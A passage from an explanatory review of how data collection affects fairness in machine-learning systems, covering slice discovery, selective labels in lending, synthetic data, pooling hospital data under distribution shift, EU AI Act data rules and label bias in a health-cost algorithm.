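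CB-SLICE can help a developer decide whether to collect data. In one slice of CelebA, the model correctly recognised that the people had blond hair and did not have big noses, but labelled men as women. About 1.5% of the men had this combination, compared with 22% of the women. More pictures of such men could teach the model that the combination also occurs among men. In another test, the model misread a handwritten 3 as a 2, so the developer would need more varied examples of 3s. But the method requires concept labels that describe the data well, and it cannot name a cause that no concept covers.

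Once someone suspects a slice, they still need to find its other members. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, ask a person whether selected cases belong to the slice and train a small classifier on the answers. On a dataset of toxic online comments, the method performed competitively using 2% to 10% of the available slice labels. In the best result, it used 250 of 12,504 labels and identified membership of one slice with 85.8% accuracy. Uncertainty sampling worked best. It suits this task because the classifier is learning where a slice begins and ends, whereas a search for confident errors has to look far from the decision boundary.

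Slices defined by identity, such as comments about women or Christians, needed only a few hundred labels, perhaps because the comments in each slice share words. Some slices defined by readers' reactions barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels. People had already defined the slices in all these tests, so the savings apply to finding where a known problem occurs in the data, not to noticing the problem.

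### Applicants whose outcomes nobody sees

All these searches need someone who can supply the true label. A person can easily label a picture of a dog, but not a refused loan application, because nobody can observe whether the applicant would have repaid. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that exist only for accepted people. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives bail as another example, since a court can observe reoffending before trial only among the defendants it releases.

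Selective labels make some mistakes permanent. A lender that overestimates how many people in a group will repay approves them, sees the defaults and can correct its model, but one that underestimates repayment refuses them and never finds out. Even a lender that keeps retraining its model on new borrowers can therefore remain too pessimistic about a group. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) shows a similar effect in a mathematical model, where a lender that never approves anyone below its cut-off can end up with too high a cut-off and select too few people from minority groups.

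The paper proposes occasionally approving people just below the cut-off. A lower bound on the score limits how risky these loans can be, and a second setting limits how often the lender makes them. Suppose that each year a lender gives 2,000 applicants from group B a score of 0.4 and refuses them all. It now approves 100 of them at random. A repaid loan earns $500 and a default loses $500, which fits a cut-off of 0.5.

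If the score is right, about 40 of the 100 borrowers will repay and 60 will default, so the trial costs $10,000. If 60% would repay, the trial earns $10,000, and the lender learns that it could have approved the other 1,900 applicants and earned a further $190,000 a year. With 100 loans, the measured repayment rate is typically off by about 5 percentage points by chance, so the lender could easily tell 40% from 60%. If each default lost the lender $2,000 instead, the same trial would cost $100,000 when the score is right, and the lender would need a repayment rate of 80% to break even.

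The lender must choose the 100 at random rather than by loan officers' impressions, which would skew the records towards people who repay. Even with random approvals, the lender learns nothing about people below the lower bound. If the score of 0.4 is right, the lender still cannot tell which 40% will repay, because the remaining error is noise.

There is little evidence on what exploration costs in practice. In *JUBILEE*'s (2026) simulation of debt collection, making 8% of decisions at random lowered the average result by about 0.5%, or roughly $1.50 per decision. Exploration is likely to cost lenders more, because a badly chosen collection method probably costs much less than an unpaid loan.

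An unpaid loan can also hurt the borrower. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) simulates a lender whose applicants gain a point on their credit score when they repay a loan and lose one when they default. Its method produced the same gap in equal opportunity as a comparison method given every applicant's outcome. But in this simulation a higher credit score always meant a higher chance of repayment, so the outcomes of approved applicants gave some indication of how refused ones would behave. The link between score and repayment may not be so simple in a real blind spot.

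### Filling gaps with real or synthetic examples

Once a lender has found a gap, it can collect data on more people of that kind or generate artificial records. *MedEqualizer* (2025) generates records for any combination of sex, race and age that has fewer than 150 patients in a medical dataset. In one version, it trains a separate generator for each of these groups, using only that group's records. Like reweighting, this adds no data on other real people, so if the few patients on record are unusual, the synthetic ones will be too. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) cites a warning that generators may produce "caricatures" of minority groups.

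Synthetic rows can still narrow a fairness gap by balancing the data. In *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, making every combination of group and outcome equally common narrows the gap in equal opportunity. As the sample grows and the generator's errors shrink, the gap approaches the one that truly balanced data would give.

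The lender's table from the first section shows how this works and how it can lead to more errors. In group B, 60 people would repay and 40 would default, and the lender refuses everyone with a score of 0.4. Suppose the lender adds 100 synthetic repayers to group B's data so that both groups have a base rate of 80%. If the generator is perfect, 40 of them will have the features that led to a score of 0.4. Across both groups, the data now contain 72 repayers and 48 defaulters with those features. A model trained on the new data gives them a score of 0.6, and the lender approves them all. The gap in equal opportunity falls from 30 percentage points to zero, but the lender also approves 48 more people who will default, and its errors rise from 44 to 60.

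The synthetic rows have raised the scores of people whose true chance of repayment is still 40%, which has much the same effect as lowering the cut-off. They have not helped the model tell repayers from defaulters. Ma and colleagues recognise that exact balance may not be the best choice. They propose a version that sets how many rows to add to each combination of group and outcome, and checks the gap and the accuracy on real data the model has not trained on.

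Synthetic data seem to work best as an addition to a large set of real examples. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) adds 40,000 synthetic scans, balanced across demographic groups, to different numbers of real ones. It measures performance on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Training data | Average | Worst group |
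|---|---|---|
| Real images, original proportions | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Real images, balanced | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 40,000 real and 40,000 synthetic | 0.85 | 0.31 |

With only 500 real images, adding the same synthetic images made the results worse, and the average result was better than with ordinary training only once there were about 20,000 real images. Hospitals with very few scans, which most need more data, should therefore not expect synthetic images to replace real ones. Even with the best mixtures of real and synthetic images, results for the worst group were far below the average.

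*Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2024) comes closest to directly comparing real and synthetic examples, using text data. People or GPT-3.5 looked at errors that two language models had made confidently, suggested why the model had failed, guessed at other ways it might fail, and wrote new examples of both kinds of failure. The researchers then retrained the models with the new examples, which came to 2% of the original training data. For comparison, they corrected the labels of the same number of existing errors and trained on those instead.

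| Added examples | Fall in confident errors |
|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 22% |
| Written by people | 16% |
| Existing errors with correct labels | 11% for one model, 7% for the other |

The newly written examples changed accuracy by about 1 percentage point or less. GPT-3.5's examples cost $46, and the ones people wrote cost $1,072. The human examples were much better on one task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. On a less familiar task, where some participants misunderstood the instructions, the human examples increased one model's errors in one test by about 5%.

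The synthetic examples probably worked better because they covered failures that the existing errors did not. GPT-3.5 was also a stronger model than the two it was used to improve, so its examples contained knowledge that those models lacked. The experiment did not compare groups of people, and the researchers had provoked the errors by altering words or letters, so it gives little evidence of how far such examples would narrow a gap between groups.

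A lender's synthetic data generator usually has no outside information about how refused applicants would have repaid. If it is trained only on approved borrowers, it can produce thousands of plausible records of young seasonal workers, but the repayment outcomes in those records are extrapolated from people the lender chose to approve. The lender can get real outcomes for refused applicants only by approving some of them or by finding data from another source on whether similar people repaid.

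## Matching the data to the place where the system is used

A lender with no loan outcomes for some kinds of applicant can look for those outcomes in records from another lender or region. Those records describe different people in a different local economy, and someone else decided which of them to approve. Hospitals face a similar choice when they consider pooling patient records. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, argue that a new source brings both more examples and distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the cases it meets in use. The extra examples tend to improve the model, but the shift tends to make it worse, so adding the source can help or harm the model overall.

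### More rows from a different population

Shen and colleagues begin with a developer who has two sources, a small one that closely resembles the place of use and a large one that resembles it less. Because new data cost money, the developer uses all of the small source before adding rows from the large one. Let n₁ be the number of rows in the small source, n the total number of rows, and d₁ and d₂ the distances of the two sources from the place of use. If distances average in proportion to rows, then once the small source has run out, the training set's distance is

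(n₁/n)·d₁ + (1 − n₁/n)·d₂.

Suppose the small source has 1,000 rows at a distance of 0.1 and the large one is at a distance of 0.5. Adding 1,000 rows from the large source raises the distance to 0.3, and adding 4,000 raises it to 0.42.

With real measures of distance, a mixture's distance is rarely the exact average of its sources' distances. For many of these measures, the formula gives the mixture's maximum distance, and the true distance may be smaller. For example, if 60% of the people where the system is used are women, a source with 50% women and another with 70% are each off by 10 percentage points, but a mixture of equal parts has exactly the right share of women.

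Adding data from another place can make estimates more accurate for one group and less accurate for another. Suppose that in both group A and group B, 60% of local applicants with seasonal income would repay. If a lender has records of 100 such applicants from each group, its estimate of either group's repayment rate is typically off by 4.9 percentage points. It can buy 300 more records per group from a region where group A also repays 60% of the time but group B repays 70% of the time. Pooling the records halves the typical error for group A to 2.4 points. For group B, the pooled estimate centres on 67.5%, so the typical error rises to 7.9 points.

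If the lender had only 10 local records from group B, its typical error for that group would be 15.5 points, and the same purchase would lower it to 10. A poorly matched source can therefore be worth having when local data are very scarce. The lender could also add a column for region so that the model can learn the difference, but the outside rows would then do much less to improve its estimates for group B locally.

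Shen and colleagues tested the two-source case on census incomes. They trained five types of model on 4,000 people from South Dakota, added 12,000 from California, and measured accuracy on other South Dakotans. In four of the five types, accuracy fell by 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points and worst-group accuracy by 2.3 to 3.5 points. On a test set that mixed the two states, accuracy was higher with the larger training set, rising from 76.8% to 78.4% for logistic regression, for example. Whether the Californian data helped therefore depended on where the model was to be used. This agrees with Ding and colleagues' finding that models trained state by state slightly outperformed a national one.

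### Twelve hospitals

The main experiment uses eICU, a public collection of records from 200,859 intensive care stays in 208 American hospitals. Shen and colleagues took the 12 hospitals with more than 2,000 stays and set aside 1,500 patients from each for training and 400 for testing. To predict which patients would die, they used logistic regression, LGBM (a method that combines many decision trees) and LSTM (a neural network designed for measurements taken over time). They repeated each experiment on 25 splits of the data and trained more than 28,000 models in all.

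They measured overall performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

Replacing a hospital's own training data with another hospital's usually made predictions worse. Training on hospital 199 instead of hospital 338 lowered the AUC at hospital 338 by 0.04. But training on hospital 199 instead of hospital 73 raised the AUC at hospital 73 by 0.06. This may be because hospital 73's 1,500 training patients included fewer than 30 deaths. Its death rate was only 1.9%, compared with 5% to 10% elsewhere.

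Adding a second hospital's data to the first's also had mixed effects. Data from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 and lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. Data that worked well as a replacement also tended to work well as an addition, with a correlation of 0.47. Mostly the same pairs of hospitals worked well together whichever type of model the researchers used, which suggests that the result depends more on the data than on the algorithm.

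### Measuring the distance between two hospitals

A hospital that wants to add data from three of the other 11 has 165 possible sets to choose from, and it would need all the data to try them. Shen and colleagues looked for an easier way to choose. They first tried summary figures, which varied widely between hospitals, with the share of Black patients, for example, ranging from 1% to 53%. But differences in age, sex, race and death rates did not significantly predict how much performance fell when a model moved from one hospital to another.

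Their distance score compares whole records instead:

1. Take records from the candidate hospital and from the hospital where the model will be used.
2. Train a classifier to tell from a record's contents which hospital it came from.
3. Average the classifier's probability for "candidate hospital" over the candidate's own records.

If the two hospitals have the same kinds of patients, the classifier does no better than chance, and the score is about 0.5. If their patients are very different, the score is close to 1. Suppose 80% of borrowers in another region own a car and 20% of the lender's own do, and the records contain no other information. With equal numbers of records from each region, the classifier gives car owners a probability of 0.8 of coming from the other region and everyone else 0.2. The score is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68.

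This score would be 0.68 even if owning a car had nothing to do with repaying a loan. It can also miss differences that matter, such as when a long time in the same job predicts repayment in one region but not in another. Shen and colleagues used a logistic classifier, which adds up the evidence from each column separately, so it cannot detect this kind of difference unless someone adds columns that combine job history with repayment. This may be why including the outcome in the records made almost no difference to how well the score worked.

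The correlation between the score and the change in AUC was −0.30, so the score accounted for about 9% of the variation between pairs of hospitals. The correlation was statistically significant, but the test assumes that all 132 pairs are independent, and each hospital appears in 22 of them. The score's main advantage is that it needs few records. Scores calculated from 100 records had a correlation of 0.97 with scores calculated from 2,000, so a hospital could ask for a small sample before negotiating for the rest.

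Shen and colleagues then used the score to choose three hospitals to add to hospital 199. Hospitals 300, 458 and 167 were the nearest, and hospitals 73, 252 and 443 the farthest. These are the results for logistic regression:

| Training data | AUC at hospital 199 |
|---|---|
| Hospital 199 only | 0.842 |
| Plus the three nearest | 0.855 |
| Plus the three farthest | 0.826 |
| Plus a mixture of all the others | 0.842 |

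The paper labels both 0.855 and 0.826 as results for the "worst three", but it also says that the nearest hospitals did best, so the higher figure must be theirs. The differences are small, and with a death rate of 5% to 10%, a test set of 400 patients includes only 20 to 40 deaths. The nearest hospitals also did best at hospital 443 with logistic regression. With the neural network, even the three farthest slightly improved the result there.

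### The same rule, opposite effects on the gap

A hospital's overall AUC can improve without narrowing the gap between its patient groups. Shen and colleagues also measured accuracy for each racial group at these two hospitals, using the same cut-off for everyone, before and after adding data from the three nearest hospitals.

| | Hospital 443 | Hospital 199 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst group, before | 32.9 points | 19.8 points |
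| Gap, after | 5.0 points | 44.8 points |
| Worst-group accuracy, before | 58.3% | 75.0% |
| Worst-group accuracy, after | 83.3% | 50.0% |

Following the rule nearly closed the accuracy gap at hospital 443 but more than doubled it at hospital 199, where the AUC had improved. At hospital 443, adding a mixture of data from all the other hospitals instead widened the gap to 41.4 points.

Shen and colleagues attribute the result at hospital 199 to small samples. Of that hospital's 2,529 patients, 42 were Black, 48 belonged to the "other" category and 3 were Asian. A test set of 400 would have about seven Black patients and eight in the "other" category, so a single patient could change either group's accuracy by more than 12 percentage points. The improvement at hospital 443 may be nearly as unreliable. More than half of its patients were Black, but it had only 83 in the "other" category and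 12 Asian patients, or about 13 and 2 in a test set. The two results are poor evidence that the rule helps one hospital and harms the other, but they show that a hospital could easily mistake chance for a change in fairness.

### Trying to predict who benefits

In April 2026, two of the three researchers studied the same 12 hospitals again with a new colleague. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) asked whether a developer could tell in advance which data would help a particular ethnic group. They trained models on data from 1,000 patients at one hospital, added 1,000 patients from another, and measured the change in accuracy for each group on 400 test patients. As a control, they added 1,000 more patients from the first hospital instead.

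Adding data often affected groups within a hospital differently. At hospital 458, adding data from any other hospital improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but nearly always reduced it for the "other" category. At hospital 420, accuracy sometimes fell for Black patients and those in the "other" category even when the extra data came from the same hospital. More data from the same hospital generally helped, but it was usually not the best addition available.

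Tan and colleagues tested three ways to choose a source for a group:

- the hospital where the group makes up the largest share of patients
- the hospital with the most patients from the group
- the hospital whose patients from that group are most similar to those at the place of use, according to the distance score

To test the last two, they added only the other hospital's patients from the group in question, usually far fewer than 1,000. With logistic regression and the decision-tree method, none of the three rules had a statistically significant relation to the change in accuracy for any group. With the neural network, all three rules predicted improvement for Black patients but not consistently for other groups.

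These rules may still be useful, even though the relation was not significant. Hospital 338 had 41 Black patients out of 2,762, so a test set of 400 would include about six, and a moderate benefit could go undetected with so few. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about quotas. Rolf and colleagues' formula assumes that new rows from a group come from the same population as the group members the model will serve. Black patients at another hospital may differ from local ones in how ill they are on arrival, how they are treated and what the staff record.

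The researchers repeated the test on MIMIC-IV, a dataset from one Boston hospital, with elective, emergency and urgent admissions as the three sources. Neither a group's share nor its number of patients predicted the change in accuracy. Three sources give only nine combinations, so only a strong relation could have been statistically significant. The same changes in accuracy appear under different ethnic groups in two of the paper's tables, so the individual figures are hard to rely on.

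### When predicted and actual base rates differ

The number most closely related to accuracy was mean discrepancy, a term used by Tan and colleagues. It is the size of the difference between the share of a group predicted to have the outcome and the share who actually have it. If a model predicts death for 12% of a group and 8% die, the mean discrepancy is 4 percentage points.

In the lender's table from the first section, 80 of the 100 people in group A would repay and the lender approves 80, so the discrepancy is zero. In group B, 60 of 100 would repay and the lender approves 40, so the discrepancy is 20 points. In group A, the lender approves 8 people who default and refuses 8 who would repay, so the errors cancel out. In group B, it approves 4 who default and refuses 24 who would repay, which produces the 20-point discrepancy.

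The discrepancy is thus the difference between the two kinds of error, while the error rate is their sum. A difference between two counts can never exceed their sum, so

mean discrepancy ≤ 1 − accuracy.

Group B's discrepancy of 20 points limits its accuracy to 80%, and its actual accuracy is 72%. Group A has a discrepancy of zero but still has an error rate of 16%, so a discrepancy of zero does not rule out errors.

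Adding data from a new source can shift the base rate in the training data away from the rate where the model will be used. Suppose 8% of patients die at the hospital that will use the model, and the hospital adds an equal number of records from another where 2% die. The combined death rate is then 5%. Unless the features explain the difference, the model will give local patients scores that are too low on average, and with a fixed cut-off it will miss more deaths. The mismatch is larger for a group with a local death rate of 12%.

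In the hospital data, groups with a larger discrepancy had lower accuracy. For every minority group, accuracy tended to rise when a new source reduced the group's discrepancy, and this relation was strong. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the source that reduces a group's discrepancy most.

This relation follows partly from the definitions, because a model that makes more errors of one kind usually has both a larger discrepancy and a lower accuracy. The rule also requires the developer to obtain each source, train a model with it and compare the model's predictions with the group's true outcomes. A developer with those outcomes could simply measure accuracy. The discrepancy is more useful when individual outcomes are missing but the group's base rate is known. For example, a lender opening a branch in a new region might have applications and the region's published default rate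 but no repayment histories, so it could calculate the discrepancy but not the accuracy.

### Choosing a source compared with recalibration

A developer can also correct scores that are too high or too low without changing the training data, by recalibrating them to match observed outcomes. Tan and colleagues used isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the outcome rate among held-out people with similar scores, but never reverses the order of two scores. If equal numbers of patients scored 0.4 and 0.6, and 30% of the first group and 20% of the second died, the method merges the two groups and gives everyone in them a score of 0.25.

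They held out 200 patients for this, from the same hospital or mixture of hospitals as the training data. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding the best, median and worst available source for each group. The second figure in each cell includes recalibration.

| Source added | Black patients | "Other" patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 / +3.4 | +6.1 / +8.7 | +2.3 / +2.8 |
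| Median | +0.6 / +1.5 | +1.2 / +0.1 | +0.7 / +2.2 |
| Worst | −4.1 / −5.9 | −3.4 / −13.0 | −3.4 / +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that combining a good source with recalibration generally works best. For White patients and those in the "other" category, the best source did work better with recalibration. For Black patients, it did slightly better without recalibration, though the difference is within the margin of error. They also claim that the combination improves the worst cases, but the figures support this only for White patients. With the worst source, recalibration made the result for the "other" category much worse.

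One likely reason is that the method fits a single correction for everyone. White patients were the majority at 11 of the 12 hospitals, so the 200 held-out patients would mostly be White. Only 10 to 20 of the 200 would have died. A correction that suits the average patient can move a small group's scores in the wrong direction. When the training data came from two hospitals, the held-out patients did too, so the correction was not fitted only to the hospital where the system would be used. A hospital with enough outcome data of its own could hold out only its own patients.

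In most cases, the best source without recalibration also beat the worst source with it, so the researchers conclude that choosing the right data matters more than recalibrating. However, the comparison favours data selection because they identified the best source after seeing the results. Even if all the sources were equally good, the highest of about a dozen noisy results would look like an improvement by chance, and the lowest would look like a loss. A hospital has to choose a source before it knows the result, so its outcome may be closer to the median row, where the gains were about 2 points at most.

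### Whether fairness carries over to another site

A hospital that buys a finished model needs to know whether a gap between groups that was small at the developer's site will stay small at its own. That depends partly on which gap it measures. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) studies sites that differ only in each group's base rate, so that within a group, people with the same outcome have the same mix of features at both sites. The model then has the same error rates for each group at both sites, so if equalized odds hold at one, they hold exactly at the other. Other fairness measures can differ between the sites even when the model is the same.

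Suppose the lender uses its model in a region where the base rate in group B is 30% instead of 60%, and nothing else differs. It still approves 60% of the repayers and 10% of the defaulters in group B.

| | First region | New region |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in approval rate | 40 points | 55 points |
| Gap in equal opportunity | 30 points | 30 points |
| Gap in error rate | 12 points | 3 points |
| Approved applicants in group B who repay | 90% | 72% |

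The model appears much fairer than before if we look only at error rates, but much less fair if we look at approval rates. It is also no longer calibrated for group B, where people with a score of 0.9 now repay 72% of the time.

In medical imaging, sites also differ in their scanners, procedures and the patients they choose to scan, so the guarantee for equalized odds may not apply. Alloula and colleagues' results suggest that these technical differences can matter more than demographic ones. Suppose one hospital X-rays its older patients in bed and its younger ones standing up. A model trained on its data may work equally well for both age groups there. But the data contain no older patients standing up, so a gap between the age groups could appear at a hospital that X-rays everyone standing.

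*Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a review of large pretrained imaging models, says that keeping performance equitable across data distributions is a fundamental challenge, partly because patient populations keep changing. It cites research suggesting that methods for improving fairness can also make models more robust. But several published evaluations of imaging models used no explicit fairness measure, and the review found no comprehensive fairness benchmarks for large pretrained models. A hospital may therefore have no published figures for judging whether a model's performance gap between patient groups would widen on its own patients.

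Developers also define success in incompatible ways, so a model that meets one definition may fail another. According to *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), some try to maximise performance for each group on data like the training data. Others assume that the training data contain misleading patterns and aim for good performance on data without them. Still others equalise rates between groups regardless of how good the predictions are.

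The primer proposes treating every fairness problem as distribution shift. An expert draws a diagram of how group membership affects the images and diagnoses, then marks each path as fair or unfair. For example, the expert might want the model to use age if older people have a disease more often, but not differences in image quality that arise because a clinic photographs one group with a worse camera. Under this approach, the fairest model is the one that would perform best on data without the unfair paths. Such data may not exist, so the result depends on whether the expert's diagram is right. A hospital would still need to test the model on its own patients.

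### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

European law will require developers of some systems to consider the place of use when they choose data. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for the data behind "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and access to essential services. Credit scoring of individuals falls under the last of these. According to the current text, reproduced on the *Article 10* page of artificialintelligenceact.eu, the data for training, validating and testing such systems must:

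- be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, given what the system is for
- have suitable statistical properties for the people or groups on whom someone will use the system
- reflect, as far as the purpose requires, the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use

Developers must also document where the data came from, look for and act against biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination, and identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance. They should pay particular attention to systems whose outputs influence later inputs. For example, a lender can only observe whether applicants repay if it approves their loans, so its refusals limit the data it can collect.

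Article 10 gives no number or test for "sufficiently representative". A combination of datasets can meet the requirements even if no single one does, so a developer may pool data from several hospitals or regions. The hospital studies suggest that checking the pooled data's demographics would not be enough, since similarity in age, sex and race did not reliably predict performance. The rule also covers testing data, which gives developers a reason to measure results on people from the place where the system is used.

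Looking for bias often requires sensitive information, such as ethnicity or health, which EU data protection law restricts. Article 10 originally contained an exception for this purpose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted that paragraph and put a broader exception in a new Article 4a. Developers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but only if:

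- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job
- they limit reuse of the data and protect them with strong security, including pseudonyms
- they control and document who has access
- no other party receives or gains access to the data
- they delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
- they record why they needed the data

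The new article extends the exception, under the same conditions, to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems, but does not oblige them to look for bias. A hospital that buys a model can therefore use the exception to compare the model's error rates by ethnicity among its own patients. Two hospitals probably could not pool their ethnicity records under this exception alone, because it bans access by other parties. Sex and age are not listed as sensitive categories, so comparing groups by either does not need the exception, although ordinary data protection rules still apply.

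Article 4a already applies, but the amending law postponed Article 10 itself. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by a law firm, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, give the same new dates:

| High-risk systems | Article 10 applies from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or credit | 2 December 2027 |
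| Systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The rules were originally due to start applying generally on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. So a lender could keep using an old model trained on another region's borrowers well after 2027.

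Developers also have little official guidance so far. Under the Act, a system is presumed to comply if it meets certain European technical standards, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's timeline, they had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

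## Better labels and additional measurements

Data from the right place can still have the wrong labels. Developers rarely notice these errors because they usually use the labels to check the model. If a lender's branch counts every late payment as a default, buying more of that branch's records only adds more labels with the same error. The lender might do better to correct its existing labels or pay for additional measurements for each borrower.

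### Three sources of label bias

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, define label bias by comparing the recorded label, Ỹ, with the outcome of interest, Y*. For a group g, there is label bias if

P(Y* = Ỹ | G = g) ≠ P(Y* = Ỹ | G ≠ g),

meaning that the records are right more often for one group than for everyone else.

The formula misses label bias when two groups have the same error rate but the errors favour one of them. Suppose clerks wrongly record 10 of every 100 borrowers in group B as defaulters and 10 of every 100 in group A as repayers. The records are 90% accurate in both groups, yet the mistakes favour group A. Li and colleagues' verbal description of label bias, a systematic mismatch that differs between groups, does cover this case. An analyst should therefore compare both kinds of mistake in each group, as well as the total.

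Label bias is defined relative to the outcome of interest, so nobody can identify it from the data alone. For example, a column showing who paid more than 30 days late may be perfectly accurate for predicting late payment and still be a biased label for predicting losses.

Li and colleagues distinguish three sources:

- **A proxy for the wrong thing.** A university wants to admit students who will succeed but trains its model on grades, which capture only part of success and may favour some groups.
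- **Measurement that errs more for one group.** Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, missed dangerously low levels about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.
- **Prejudiced human judgement.** People who scored higher on a test of sexism were less likely to notice gender bias in image search results.

The sources can overlap. For example, an employer that uses past promotions to measure skill is relying on a proxy, and managers' prejudices may have influenced those promotions.

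*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) cites evidence that models tolerate random label errors well but are sensitive to label bias even at modest scales.

### Health costs as a proxy for health needs

The best-known example of label bias is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for high-risk care management programmes, which give people with complex health needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. Health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year in the United States, by industry estimates.

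Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, along with their medical records and costs from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were at or above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

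The researchers compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients with the same score also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, so the difference was not only in the number of diagnoses.

The algorithm's scores were close to calibrated for cost in both groups, so a check against its own label would have found little wrong. Among patients with the median score, average costs the following year were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. Among those in the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 and $34,059, respectively.

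But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than White patients. They had fewer planned operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty made it harder for patients to get care even when they had insurance, and that mistrust and doctors' attitudes also reduced spending. A model that predicted cost perfectly would therefore underestimate Black patients' needs.

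To test other labels, the researchers trained three models on the same patients with the same method, again leaving out race. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label predicted | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
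| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients without adding any patients or features. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters if the programme is mainly meant to save money.

A more widely quoted figure, 46.5%, comes from a simulation with the original algorithm. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above that percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year in question, which a model can only predict, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

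Doctors corrected only a little of the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores. Choosing the same number of patients by predicted chronic conditions would have raised the share to 29.2%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same pattern. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

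The new label may still be biased. A chronic condition counts only after someone diagnoses it, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* lists underdiagnosis from poor access to care as a common source of label bias. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, counting diagnoses will also understate those patients' needs. The hospital also assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from the programme, but none of these labels measures how much a patient would benefit.

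### Buying more labels of the same kind

The hospital's records included measures of health, so researchers could compare them with cost. Without a second measure, an institution may think it is making a model fairer while making it less fair. In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 100 people, 50 of whom are qualified for a job. The labels in the employer's records are correct for group A but mark only 10 of the 50 qualified people in group B as qualified. As the employer buys more records labelled this way, its model gets better at predicting the labels, until it rejects everyone in group B.

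| | Early model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in group A | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy in group B, by the records | 57% | 90% |
| True accuracy in group B | 65% | 50% |
| Gap in accuracy, by the records | 13 points | 10 points |
| True gap in accuracy | 5 points | 30 points |

According to the records, the gap has narrowed and group A is now worse off, but the true gap has grown sixfold and group B is worse off. If these were two competing models, an employer that chose the one with the smaller recorded gap would pick the wrong one. Testing on held-out rows would not help, because their labels contain the same mistakes.

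Li and colleagues found all three problems in experiments with active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the cases for which to buy labels. They compared five strategies:

- random choice
- uncertainty sampling
- adaptive sampling, which is based on Abernethy and colleagues' method and often draws from the group with the worse results
- adaptive sampling that also favours uncertain cases
- fair active learning, which weighs uncertainty against the expected improvement in a fairness measure

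The first test used the Adult census data, with income as a proxy for something like deserved pay. To simulate the outcome of interest, the researchers relabelled randomly chosen low-earning women as positive until the positive rate for women rose from about 10% to match the men's rate of about 30%. This means changing the labels of roughly a fifth of all women. The algorithms were given only the original labels. They started with five men and five women and acquired labels one at a time, up to 200. The researchers averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

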